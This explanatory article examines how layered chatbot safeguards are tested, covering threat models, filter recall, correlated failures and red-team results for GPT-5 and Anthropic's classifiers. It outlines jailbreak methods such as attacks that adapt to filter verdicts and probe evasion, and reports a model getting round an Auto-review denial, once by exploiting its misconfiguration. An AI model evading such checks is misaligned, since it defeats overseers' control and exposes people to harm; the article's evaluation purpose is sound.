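Sometimes another company stands between the developer and the provider. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that passes a developer's end-user identifiers to providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Every company in the chain has to pass each identifier on unchanged, or the provider will again see many users as one.

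### Why better refusal training may not fix the fault

Refusal training makes a chatbot less likely to answer a harmful request, but it doesn't change which files reach the filter or what happens when the filter is down, so faults there can remain after the model improves.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attacks designed to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To illustrate how a component fault would affect the overall result, suppose each model had a hypothetical external filter that caught 80% of the attacks the model failed to refuse.

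| Model | Attacks that succeed if the filter works | Attacks that succeed if a fault bypasses the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.2% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 8.5% |

Better training cuts successful attacks to about a fifth whether or not the filter works. But bypassing the filter multiplies successful attacks by five for either model, so Astra with a bypassed filter would do slightly worse than Sol with a working one. The refusal rates come from attacks built to beat OpenAI's earlier models, so they don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

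OpenAI's tests of Auto-review also separate a model's behaviour from a fault in its surroundings. Auto-review is a Codex feature in which a second model examines certain commands before they run outside a sandbox. The researchers recorded what a model did right after Auto-review denied its request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs. It usually repeated a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited poor configuration of Auto-review itself, while Astra did neither.

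Astra behaved better, but the configuration was just as poor as before, so connecting a different model to the same set-up could expose the gap again. This test had no outside attacker, but the same reasoning applies when there is one. A well-trained model may never use a gap by itself, but someone who finds a new jailbreak may still make it do so.

Testing the model alone won't reveal such gaps either. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests of Astra without the production safeguards to measure the model layer. That is a sensible way to measure training, but a perfect score wouldn't show whether the filter received uploaded files.

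Ordinary software engineering can find and repair many component faults. A programmer can write a test that uploads a file and confirms that the filter received it, then run the test after every change to the service. Another test can switch the filter off and confirm that orders stop. Each test either passes or fails, whereas a developer can never try every wording that might mislead a classifier. But the tests cover only the routes and failures that somebody thought to test. OpenAI's cybersecurity guide therefore also recommends separate limits on files and network access, which restrict the damage when a review goes wrong.

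Other repairs need more than a software change. For example, giving a filter the whole conversation helps only if the filter can interpret it, and processing the extra text takes more computing power.

### When one incident involves both kinds of attack

Most of the filters in these examples are neural networks, so token-level attacks can work against them too. A harmful answer that gets past a filter could therefore count as the result of an attack on a network or on a component, which might make the distinction seem pointless.

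The distinction depends on which repair would have stopped the incident. One test is whether a careful person could have judged the message correctly from the same text the filter received. If a customer misspells "greyhound", a person would still recognise the breed, so the fault is in how the filter interpreted its input, and normalisation or further training could help. If the filter received only "The second one", a person could not tell what the customer meant either. The repair is then to supply the customer's question, because further training would not help.

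Some incidents involve both a token-level weakness and a component fault, and both need repair. Suppose the customer's uploaded file contains the misspelled breed. The file has to reach the filter, and the filter has to be retrained to recognize the misspelling. Making only one of these repairs would still leave the customer with a recommendation.

In other cases, either repair might be enough. The shop could train its filter on Welsh or stop accepting Welsh messages. Anthropic faced a similar choice with requests whose parts were scattered through harmless material. Its input filter received every part, so better training might have helped it put them together. Anthropic instead extended the check to the answer, where the model often reassembled the parts in a form the classifier already recognised. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest training the chatbot to resist attempts to disguise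 its output, which would repair the model layer.

The distinction between misreading an input and never receiving it matters most when a service adds a second filter. Combining different kinds of filter helps against misreadings, but two text filters that receive only the typed message will miss any uploaded file, however different their training. Assuming that the filters fail independently would give a much higher estimate of recall for the pair than for either filter alone, but the pair's actual recall for uploaded files would be zero.

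## Why does the whole pipeline need its own threat model?

A threat model describes the attack that a defence has to withstand. In it, the developer specifies what they want to protect and from whom, what access, knowledge and budget the attacker has, and what counts as a successful attack. Without one, nobody can check a claim that a chatbot is secure, because a service that stops a casual attacker may fail against a professional who spends a month on it.

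*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a specific attacker, a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a chatbot's help. A developer can use this description to estimate how long testers should try and what resources they need. Attacks by a well-funded team of experts would need a separate threat model.

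### Two threat models for one chatbot

In many jailbreak studies, researchers attack the model alone. They send prompts straight to it, read everything it writes and count the harmful answers. Someone who attacks a deployed service doesn't have this direct access to the model.

| | Model alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | The model's trained tendency to refuse | The people whom an answer or action could harm, and the service's usefulness to everyone else |
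| From whom | Anyone who can send the model a prompt | Users, and outsiders who plant text in files or web pages |
| Access | Direct, with every answer visible and sometimes the weights too | Through an account and the product's features, with only the displayed text visible |
| Knowledge | The model, and perhaps how its developer trained it | Anything from public documents to the filters' internal policies |
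| Budget | Prompts and computing time | Time, money and accounts, some of which the service may ban |
| Success | The model writes a harmful answer | A harmful and usable answer gets past every check, often enough to complete a plan |

Testing the model alone can therefore make the service look less safe than it is, if the output filter would have blocked most of the harmful answers, or safer than it is, if attackers can use a route the testers never tried, such as file uploads.

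A service may also need more than one threat model for the whole system. Someone who plants instructions on a web page has no account to lose and may never see the chatbot's reply. That attacker usually wants the chatbot to take an action, such as sending an email that contains private data, so account bans and a filter on the displayed answer offer little protection.

### When does an attack succeed?

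Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, express the difference between the two kinds of success as formulas. Let P be the prompt, LLM(P) the model's answer and G the attacker's harmful goal. A judge, which can be a person or another model, gives a 1 if the answer achieves the goal and a 0 if it doesn't. Against the model alone, the attacker needs only one thing:

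Judge(LLM(P), G) = 1

Now put a filter F before and after the model. It gives a 1 to text it flags and a 0 to text it passes. The attacker then needs a prompt that meets three conditions at once:

F(P) = 0

F(LLM(P)) = 0

Judge(the text that reaches the user, G) = 1

The last condition matters because a refusal can easily meet the other two. Xin and colleagues report a "pass rate", the share of attempts that the filter didn't flag at either stage. For one automated attack on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, the pass rate with OpenAI's moderation filter was 57%. But the model gave a harmful answer in only 17% of attempts, so at least 40% of attempts passed the filter without producing one. Treating the pass rate as the success rate would therefore overstate the service's vulnerability by a factor of more than three.

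The formulas describe a simple pipeline and have to be adapted for real services. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the conversation, so the second condition becomes F(P, LLM(P)) = 0. If the service displays the answer before the filter finishes, the attacker may succeed even if the filter later flags the text. If the chatbot has tools, the judge has to examine what the chatbot did as well as what it wrote.

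A harmful answer also has to be useful, and a yes-or-no judge can miss this because an answer may contain forbidden material but be too vague or too full of errors to help anyone. Clymer and colleagues therefore grade answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. The developer can require a minimum grade as a fourth condition. This can exclude many apparent successes, because evading a filter can greatly reduce the model's accuracy, as the science questions put to Claude Opus 4 showed.

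In one test of GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks through the API. They reported 46 in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that only three of these contained specific information of practical use for a biological weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. The number of successes is therefore 46 if success means a reported jailbreak, three if it means a useful answer from the model, and zero if it means a useful answer that reaches the user.

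### What a refusal gives away

An attacker who faces the whole system has to beat several components, and changing the attack to work better against one can make it less effective against another. But the attacker can also choose among the service's models, interfaces and features, and needs only one route with weak checks.

The way a service refuses can help an attacker choose which component to attack next. Suppose the pet shop's chatbot shows a stock message when the input filter blocks a question, but politely explains the shop's policy when the model declines. A customer can then tell which of the two refused. A reply that stops halfway suggests that the output filter cut it off.

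Xin and colleagues measured how much an attacker can gain from a filter's verdicts. They used a published program that revises its prompt after each failure, and aimed it at Mistral-7B, another small open model. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. When they added OpenAI's moderation filter but left the program unchanged, the rate fell to 28.4%. When the program also took the filter's verdict into account, the rate rose to 88.3%.

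The filter therefore stopped about 71% of otherwise successful attacks by a program that ignored it, but less than 10% of those by a program that could react to it. Xin and colleagues emphasise that the filter still made the attack take more effort, since the average number of rounds rose from about two to 3.4. That increase matters little if attackers can retry without penalty. They call the analysis preliminary, and it covers one attack, one filter and one old model, but it is a good reason to distrust any filter's score when it was measured against attackers who didn't know the filter was there.

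A service can reveal less by giving every refusal the same wording and roughly the same delay. But a customer with a harmless question then can't tell what to rephrase, and a programmer can't tell a blocked message from a fault. Limiting how many times a user can try also reduces what they learn. That limit is part of the threat model, but tests of a model alone leave it out.

### Making attempts expensive

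When researchers attack a model on their own computer, a failed attempt uses only a little computing time. On a deployed service, it may also add a flag to the attacker's account. OpenAI reports that in a public contest Gray Swan ran against GPT-5, people trying to jailbreak the system triggered a block once every four messages on average.

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 2% chance of success and the service bans an account after ten blocked messages. The attacker needs 50 attempts on average to get one answer and loses between four and five accounts along the way. If identity checks mean that each new account takes two days to set up, getting that answer takes about nine days. Without bans, the attacker could make all 50 attempts in an afternoon.

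Most plans that could do great harm require answers to more than one question, and OpenAI expects anyone planning severe biological harm to probe GPT-5 persistently for weeks or months. Finding a new jailbreak for each question would take an attacker a very long time. A universal jailbreak works on many questions without redesign, which removes most of that work, so OpenAI made preventing universal jailbreaks the main focus of its safeguards.

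Clymer and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose an attacker can put Q requests a day to a model without safeguards, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. The attacker then makes the same progress in

r/Q + E(r) days

In an invented example, an attacker's plan needs 200 answers and takes 20 days without safeguards, at ten answers a day. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the plan takes 120 days, and many people would give up. If the attacker spends 15 days finding a universal jailbreak that then takes almost no time to use, the plan takes 35 days. To estimate the remaining risk, a developer also has to estimate how long attackers are willing to persist. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

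Time also lets the developer respond. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example pays people who report jailbreaks and retrains the model and its classifiers on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. In one simulation, the risk became unacceptable three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer able to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would have acted in time. OpenAI keeps a rapid-response team on call around the clock for Astra and checks that jailbreaks from earlier tests still fail.

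Bans mainly punish people for searching for a jailbreak, so they are weaker against someone who already has one. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI replied that creating it in practice would have raised many flags and eventually led to a ban. That seems right for a lone attacker who starts from nothing. But someone else could use the jailbreak once it has been found, and if it evades every live check, using it may raise few flags. Clymer and colleagues expect people with no harmful plans of their own to find and share jailbreaks, so they let their testers search the internet for existing methods and buy them.

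The argument also depends on harm taking time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. An AI agent, for example, can delete a company's database with one bad command. Bans and patches would come too late, so the threat model has to require that the checks stop the first attempt.

### Does every extra layer multiply the protection?

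The backstop formula multiplies together the share of attacks that each check misses, so a few mediocre checks can look very safe in combination. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that extremely high safety typically requires combining checks in this way. But the formula is valid only if the checks fail independently, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for attacks that all of the checks miss.

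Readers can easily mislead themselves by multiplying GPT-5's published figures together. In OpenAI's tests, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of a set of difficult prompts about biological weapons. The topical classifier had a recall of 96.0%, and the monitor behind it had a recall of 83.8%. A reader who multiplies the two recalls might conclude that the pair catches about 80% of dangerous material. Multiplying the remaining 20% by 7.9%, the same reader might conclude that only about 1.5% of the difficult prompts would succeed.

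OpenAI doesn't make this calculation, and it would be wrong to, because the three figures come from different test sets. The monitor's set deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. None of the figures measures how the classifier and monitor perform on the prompts that got past the model, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 1.5%.

Engineers met the same problem long before chatbots. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson tested whether software would be more reliable if several teams wrote separate programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a task.

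Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents fail together when nobody is trying to exploit the checks. Each check examined 560 agent actions that it should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected from independent errors.

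Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would produce the same result:

Equivalent layers = ln(share that every check misses) / ln(typical share that one check misses)

The "typical share" is the geometric mean, which for two checks is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two judges together count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge count as about 2.1. This supports the advice to combine different kinds of check and shows why a check's own score is a poor guide to its value. Adding more rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through.

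The low miss rate of rules and a judge combined may not hold under attack. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. If that action is no easier for the judge to recognise, the pair's miss rate rises from 1.3% to 10.5%. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set drawn from areas they weren't written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did include an attacker. They begin by separating three questions that discussions of independence tend to confuse:

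- Can an attacker get the same forbidden requests past both safeguards, using a different prompt for each?
- Does the same prompt get past both?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled pipeline?

Multiplying the safeguards' bypass rates is meant to estimate how often the same prompt gets past all of them, but the usual experiment attacks each safeguard separately and so tests only whether the same requests are vulnerable. A fluent prompt may get past a filter that looks for improbable text, while an odd string may get past a classifier that looks for harmful meaning. Each safeguard could therefore fail on every request even if no single prompt gets past both. Even testing the same prompt on each safeguard separately may not show whether it would get through the pipeline, because an early check can change what later checks receive.

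Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and attacked each with a program that was given the identity of the safeguard. Without safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. Five of the safeguards made no clear difference, one lowered the rate to 65%, and a separate classifier lowered it to 3%. When they switched to a different kind of attack with a thirtieth of the search budget, that classifier let through 19%. The 3% rate therefore applies only to the first kind of attack.

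One of the safeguards was a probe on the model's middle layers. It blocked 89% of harmful requests in plain wording but none of the prompts the program had prepared, because the program steered the probe's score into the range of harmless text. On a second model, the same kind of probe blocked about half of the program's prompts. Someone who had tested this probe only on plain requests would have relied on a safeguard that could fail completely under attack.

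The safeguards also tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 for pairs that didn't include the strong classifier. But two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, so the overlap needn't come from similarity between the safeguards. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and when Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, 71% of the association disappeared. Different kinds of safeguard may therefore still fail together on the easiest requests.

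In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks succeeded against combined safeguards than the researchers predicted by multiplying the separate measurements. The same method predicted that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite a study in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a pipeline of several safeguards. A second check still helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, but measuring how much it helps requires testing the combination.

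### What a test has to specify

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan for such tests, and Clymer and colleagues built their example on it. The developer describes the attacker, the harm and the safeguards, tests the safeguards, and then argues from the results that the risk is acceptable. The developer has to report several details of the test so that others can interpret the result.

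One is the exact configuration, including model versions, thresholds, the order of the checks and account settings. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Meta's Prompt Guard flagged every plainly worded harmful prompt and nearly all the jailbreaks, but Wang and colleagues found that it missed 94% of fluent attacks. Different prompts may explain some of that gap, but the two teams probably also used different versions or settings of the classifier. Configurations can also change during a test. Yang found that a provider had substituted an older model in 50 of 112 batches, and most of the substitutions were visible only because the software had recorded which model answered each call.

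The report also has to state what the testers knew. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute its content policy, the monitor's design and the monitor's written reasoning. The testers found a jailbreak that beat every layer, but an outsider without this information would have found it much harder to discover. The result therefore shows that the defence relied partly on secrecy, not that ordinary users could find the jailbreak. A test without inside knowledge would have measured how long that secrecy lasts, which is an equally reasonable goal.

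The number of attempts means little unless the testers are skilled and motivated. Clymer and colleagues recommend testers who are more competent than the expected attacker, with at least the same resources and large payments for success. They also advise against testers who own shares in the company, who might prefer to find nothing. Beyond its normal patching, the developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' prompts, or the safeguards will look strong only against these testers.

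If the service keeps banning testers, they spend their time opening new accounts and find fewer weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding the time they would have needed to open a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get round the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers can't use but criminals can.

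Judging the output is difficult because an automated judge has safety training of its own and may refuse to grade an answer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second judge found that 167 of these were harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by seven to nine percentage points for most of the safeguards. Tests of escalation raise a similar question about how to count cases that a check sends to a human reviewer. When Yang counted those as stopped instead of missed, five conclusions reversed. The right choice depends on whether the service has a reviewer who will act in time.

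Finally, testers also need to count the harmless messages that the same configuration blocks. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the Prompt Guard set-up that caught every harmful prompt also flagged every harmless one, while Llama Guard caught 96% of the same harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. The harmless messages also need to resemble real use. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks, and a test set of short questions would miss those interruptions.

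## How well do layered checks hold when tested together?

Academic researchers test layered checks by building pipelines from models and filters that others can obtain, so outsiders can repeat the work. However, the models are often old by the time the results appear. AI companies test the services people use, sometimes with outside help, and choose which results to publish.

### Six filters against published attacks

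In an academic test, Xin and colleagues gathered 417 harmful prompts in ten categories from five existing test sets, removing near-duplicates. They paired each prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they matched a request for help making a bomb with a request for the history of bomb technology. They then applied ten published attacks to the harmful prompts and tested them on five small open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, though they did not try every attack on every model. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

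The researchers ran the results through six filters. Besides Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and OpenAI's moderation filter, they used InjecGuard, which builds on Prompt Guard and is designed to raise fewer false alarms, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with no special training for the task. The sixth filter, GradSafe, pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and calculates how a language model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Jailbreaks tend to produce a recognisable pattern in these changes. This method can therefore judge prompts but not answers.

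Without filters, the attacks' success rates depended heavily on the model, ranging from 42% to 99% against Mistral-7B and from 5% to 56% against Llama-3.1-8B. With o3 as the filter, at most 9% of attempts got through in any combination of attack and model. Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, so earlier studies may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

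### From passing the filters to succeeding

An attempt that passes the filters may still fail, because the model may refuse or give a useless answer. For most combinations, Xin and colleagues published how often attempts passed a filter and how often they succeeded without one, but not how often the same attempt did both. The two published rates still set limits on that missing rate.

TAP is a program that revises its prompts after each failure. Out of 100 attempts on Mistral-7B, 98 got a harmful answer when there was no filter, and 28 passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Only two attempts failed to get a harmful answer, so at least 26 of the 28 that passed the filter also got one. The end-to-end success rate was therefore between 26% and 28%. In general, the end-to-end rate can't be higher than the smaller of the two rates or lower than their sum minus 100%.

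| Attack and target | Succeeded without a filter | Passed OpenAI's filter | Possible end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP on Mistral-7B | 98% | 28% | 26–28% |
| Nested fictional scenes on Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Request posed as a coding task, on Llama-2-7B | 19% | 81% | 0–19% |
| Rewritten request inside a scenario, on GPT-4o | 76% | 39% | 15–39% |

The attacks in the top two rows have almost the same pass rate, but one got a harmful answer past the filter about a quarter of the time, while the other never got a harmful answer. A pass rate is an upper limit on an attack's success rate, and the two are close only when the model resists very little.

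Input and output filtering helped against different attacks. When an attack posed a request to GPT-4o as a coding task, OpenAI's filter flagged 10% of the prompts but 59% of the answers. For an attack that escalates over several turns, it flagged 76% of the prompts and 10% of the answers. Xin and colleagues' figures suggest that the prompts gave this second attack away, although they credit the harmful answer at the end. Few of the answers may have been harmful, since the attack succeeded only 43% of the time.

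In Xin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard flagged 95% of the multi-turn prompts to GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues reported that 97% of requests spread over several turns got past it. The two teams used different attacks, and they may have shown the filter different amounts of the conversation.

Some entries in Xin and colleagues' tables can't be correct. For one attack on GPT-4o, they report that Prompt Guard both flagged 99% of prompts and let 29% of attempts through. Small differences between entries therefore deserve little weight.

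### Which filters can tell harmful from harmless?

Xin and colleagues measured recall and false positives on the prompts before any attack had disguised them. They measured delay on multi-turn attacks, including the time spent on both input and output filtering.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Average delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
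| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

Prompt Guard flagged every plain prompt in this set-up, so its very low pass rates are not evidence that it can recognise an attack. Xin and colleagues mention the false alarms but also cite Prompt Guard as one of the two filters that stop even the stealthiest attacks, a claim that only the o3 results support.

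Nearly every attack is detected by at least one filter, but a service doesn't know in advance which filter will catch the next one. To benefit, it would have to run all of them and block every message that any of them flagged. With Prompt Guard included, that would block every message. With the other five, it would block at least 14% of the harmless prompts, and about 36% if their errors were independent.

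Llama Guard and o3 are the more realistic choices. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and the published rates apply. Llama Guard would catch 96 of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 594 harmless ones, while o3 would catch 99 and wrongly flag 1,386, which is 792 more false alarms for three more catches. Real traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because the researchers chose harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Many of the errors involved words such as "bomb" in a historical question, much like "kill" in the message about coffee.

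Recall on plain prompts is a poor guide to recall under attack. Llama Guard let through 48% of the attempts that PAIR, another prompt-writing program, made on GPT-4o. PAIR succeeded 54% of the time without a filter, so its success rate against the filter and model together could have been anywhere from 2% to 48%, depending on how many of the attempts that passed the filter also worked on GPT-4o.

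Running o3 on a million exchanges would cost roughly $9,600, or about one cent each. Using it only as a second-line check on the 6% that a faster filter might escalate would cost about $580.

### How much does a filter raise the attacker's cost?

None of those attacks had been designed to beat the filters. As described earlier, the TAP program recovered most of its success against Mistral-7B once it took the verdicts of OpenAI's moderation filter into account. Xin and colleagues still consider the extra rounds of revision it needed a meaningful increase in the attacker's effort.

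According to the paper's text, the attack needed nearly twice as many rounds of revision, but the measured increase was 68%, or 38% for successful attacks alone. Because some attacks fail, it's more informative to divide the average number of rounds by the success rate, which gives the number of rounds an attacker would need for each success.

| Attacker | Rounds per attack | Success rate | Rounds per success |
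|---|---|---|---|
| No filter in place | 2.03 | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| Ignores the filter | 2.03 | 28.4% | 7.1 |
| Responds to the filter | 3.42 | 88.3% | 3.9 |

By this measure, the filter nearly doubles the rounds needed per success for an attacker who responds to it, so the researchers' claim holds. However, the increase is less than two rounds of an automated program, which is unlikely to discourage anyone with a serious purpose. An attacker who responds to the filter also needs little more than half as many rounds per success as one who ignores it.

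Mistral-7B refused almost nothing, so the filter did nearly all the blocking in this test. With a model that refuses more, an attacker would need prompts that each get past both the model and the filter, which could take much more effort. Measuring that effort requires stronger models and more persistent attackers, and most evidence from such tests comes from companies.

### Testing GPT-5's layers separately

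OpenAI tested GPT-5's biological safeguards one layer at a time before letting people attack them together. The company reported all the figures in this part, including those for outside testers.

OpenAI tested the model layer with two sets of prompts, counting an answer as safe if the model refused or stayed too general to help. The first set came from experts with relevant doctorates who had tried to get forbidden information. GPT-5's main reasoning model answered 92.1% of these safely, compared with 82.9% for its predecessor, o3. The second set contained high-risk and borderline prompts resembling real traffic. The main model answered 95.7% of these safely, compared with 89.9% for o3. A smaller GPT-5 model did slightly better than the main one on both sets, at 93.6% and 96.8%.

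OpenAI says the other safeguards have to help with the remaining prompts. The model looked considerably stronger against known jailbreaks in ordinary categories such as violence and hate, giving safe answers at least 99.5% of the time. However, testing with a fixed set of old attacks can make a model seem safer than it would be against new ones.

For the two external checks, OpenAI reused results from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product with the same classifier and monitor. It did not repeat the tests with GPT-5. The published rates therefore don't show whether GPT-5's responses are easier or harder for the monitor to judge than ChatGPT agent's.

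| Check | What it had to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

About a quarter of the conversations the classifier flagged had nothing to do with biology. Those mistakes mainly waste computing, because the monitor can clear them. About a third of the monitor's flags were also wrong, and these mistakes are more serious because the monitor controls what the user can see. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted lower precision to catch more of the dangerous content.

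Multiplying the two recalls, 0.960 × 0.838, gives about 0.80. If both rates applied to the same dangerous messages, the pair would catch between 79.8% and 83.8% of them, whether or not the checks' errors were independent.

The larger problem is that the two checks were tested on different sets. The classifier had to recognise biology in general, and its recall might be lower when someone is hiding the topic. The monitor's set included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its recall on more obvious material is probably higher. The 80% figure illustrates how escalation works, but nobody measured it for GPT-5.

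### People attacking GPT-5's whole system

OpenAI also hired people with biology training to attack the system with a prototype of the monitor switched on. In one campaign, they tried to draw harmful conversations out of GPT-5 and o3, and judged GPT-5 safer in 60% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). In another, they tried to extract as much as possible of the information on ten checklists about biological weapons. They got similar amounts from the two models, though often slightly more from o3.

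These differences are smaller than those on the fixed prompts. On the experts' prompts, GPT-5 gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as o3. The measures aren't directly comparable, but unlike a fixed list of prompts, people can adapt when a model refuses.

The third campaign was the search for jailbreaks through the API that produced 46 reports. The testers shared discoveries over ten days, and each report took about eight hours of work. Half of the testers had considerable experience attacking OpenAI's models.

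Three outside organisations also tested the safeguards: Gray Swan, the AI safety research group FAR.AI, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Gray Swan had participants work on the same ten checklists and received 277 high-quality jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts, a rate of just under 1%. FAR.AI spent 80 hours testing the system.

| Testers | What got past the model or some of the checks | What got past every layer |
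|---|---|---|
| Experts hired by OpenAI | 46 reported jailbreaks, three of practical use | None of the three, according to OpenAI |
| Gray Swan | 277 reported jailbreaks in six groups | None of the 60 that OpenAI examined |
| FAR.AI | Several partial weaknesses and one general method | One possible attack, with much poorer answers |
| UK AISI | Several jailbreaks that kept the model's full ability | One jailbreak |

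The external monitor contributed greatly to these results. OpenAI examined ten examples from each of Gray Swan's six groups and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The automated grader had misjudged the other two, which contained nothing that needed blocking. UK AISI's other jailbreaks also defeated the model's refusals but not the monitor.

However, a sample of 58 can't rule out some misses. If the monitor missed 5% of such jailbreaks, it would have a one-in-20 chance of catching all 58. At that rate, about 14 of the 277 reports could have contained an answer that reached the user. The sample also included the same number from each group, so a large group with varied attacks would have been checked less thoroughly than a small one.

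OpenAI says the monitor "would have" blocked both Gray Swan's examples and the three useful answers the hired experts obtained. Checking a finished answer shows whether the monitor recognises it, but not what the attacker would have done after a block. UK AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and respond to it, and they found the jailbreak that got past everything. TAP also did far better once it could respond to a filter, which suggests that OpenAI's result understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

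OpenAI was patching the successful jailbreak when it released GPT-5. It judged the remaining risk acceptable because it expected new universal jailbreaks to be hard to find and thought it could discover and patch them quickly.

### A later jailbreak of GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested the safeguards again on GPT-5.5, a later model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

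The GPT-5.5 test shows that a single method can defeat a service with several layers on every request in a test. The six hours don't necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 was easier to break than GPT-5, because the tests covered different subjects and experienced testers may have started with methods from earlier work. They also don't measure how long an outsider would need.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with most of the leading AI companies, Davies reports that the team broke every advanced model it tested, although companies that invested in safeguards had made attacks much harder. His account agrees with Xin and colleagues' claim about the effort attacks require, but it concerns far more capable models and attackers. It also means that the time and skill an attack requires are better measures of progress than whether a jailbreak exists.

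### Four versions of Anthropic's system

To measure progress, Cunningham and colleagues had testers in a bounty programme look for universal jailbreaks against four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The testers were given eight forbidden questions, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack was classed as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions. It worked on a question if the answer contained at least half of the detail that the model would give without safeguards.

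| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but the counts are very small. At the original filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate of the two exchange classifiers, the chance of one or none would be nearly half. The test gives little reason to think that the final system is harder to break than the version just before it.

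The evidence that exchange classifiers improved on separate filters is stronger. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the original filters. If all four systems were equally strong, a difference at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't quite right because testers repeat and improve their own methods.

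The tests also changed between versions. Anthropic used different questions and payments for the third system, and the classifiers guarded three different Claude models.

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts, almost two a minute, so they presumably sent many of them with automated tools. The vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover, which Anthropic describes as the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum tends to be shorter when testers find more vulnerabilities, so this comparison partly reflects how many they found in each system.

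Discovery times for the most serious attacks support the same conclusion but are just as limited. Testers found four jailbreaks of the original filters that produced answers to all eight questions with at least half of the unprotected model's detail. These took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found one such jailbreak of the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none of the final system.

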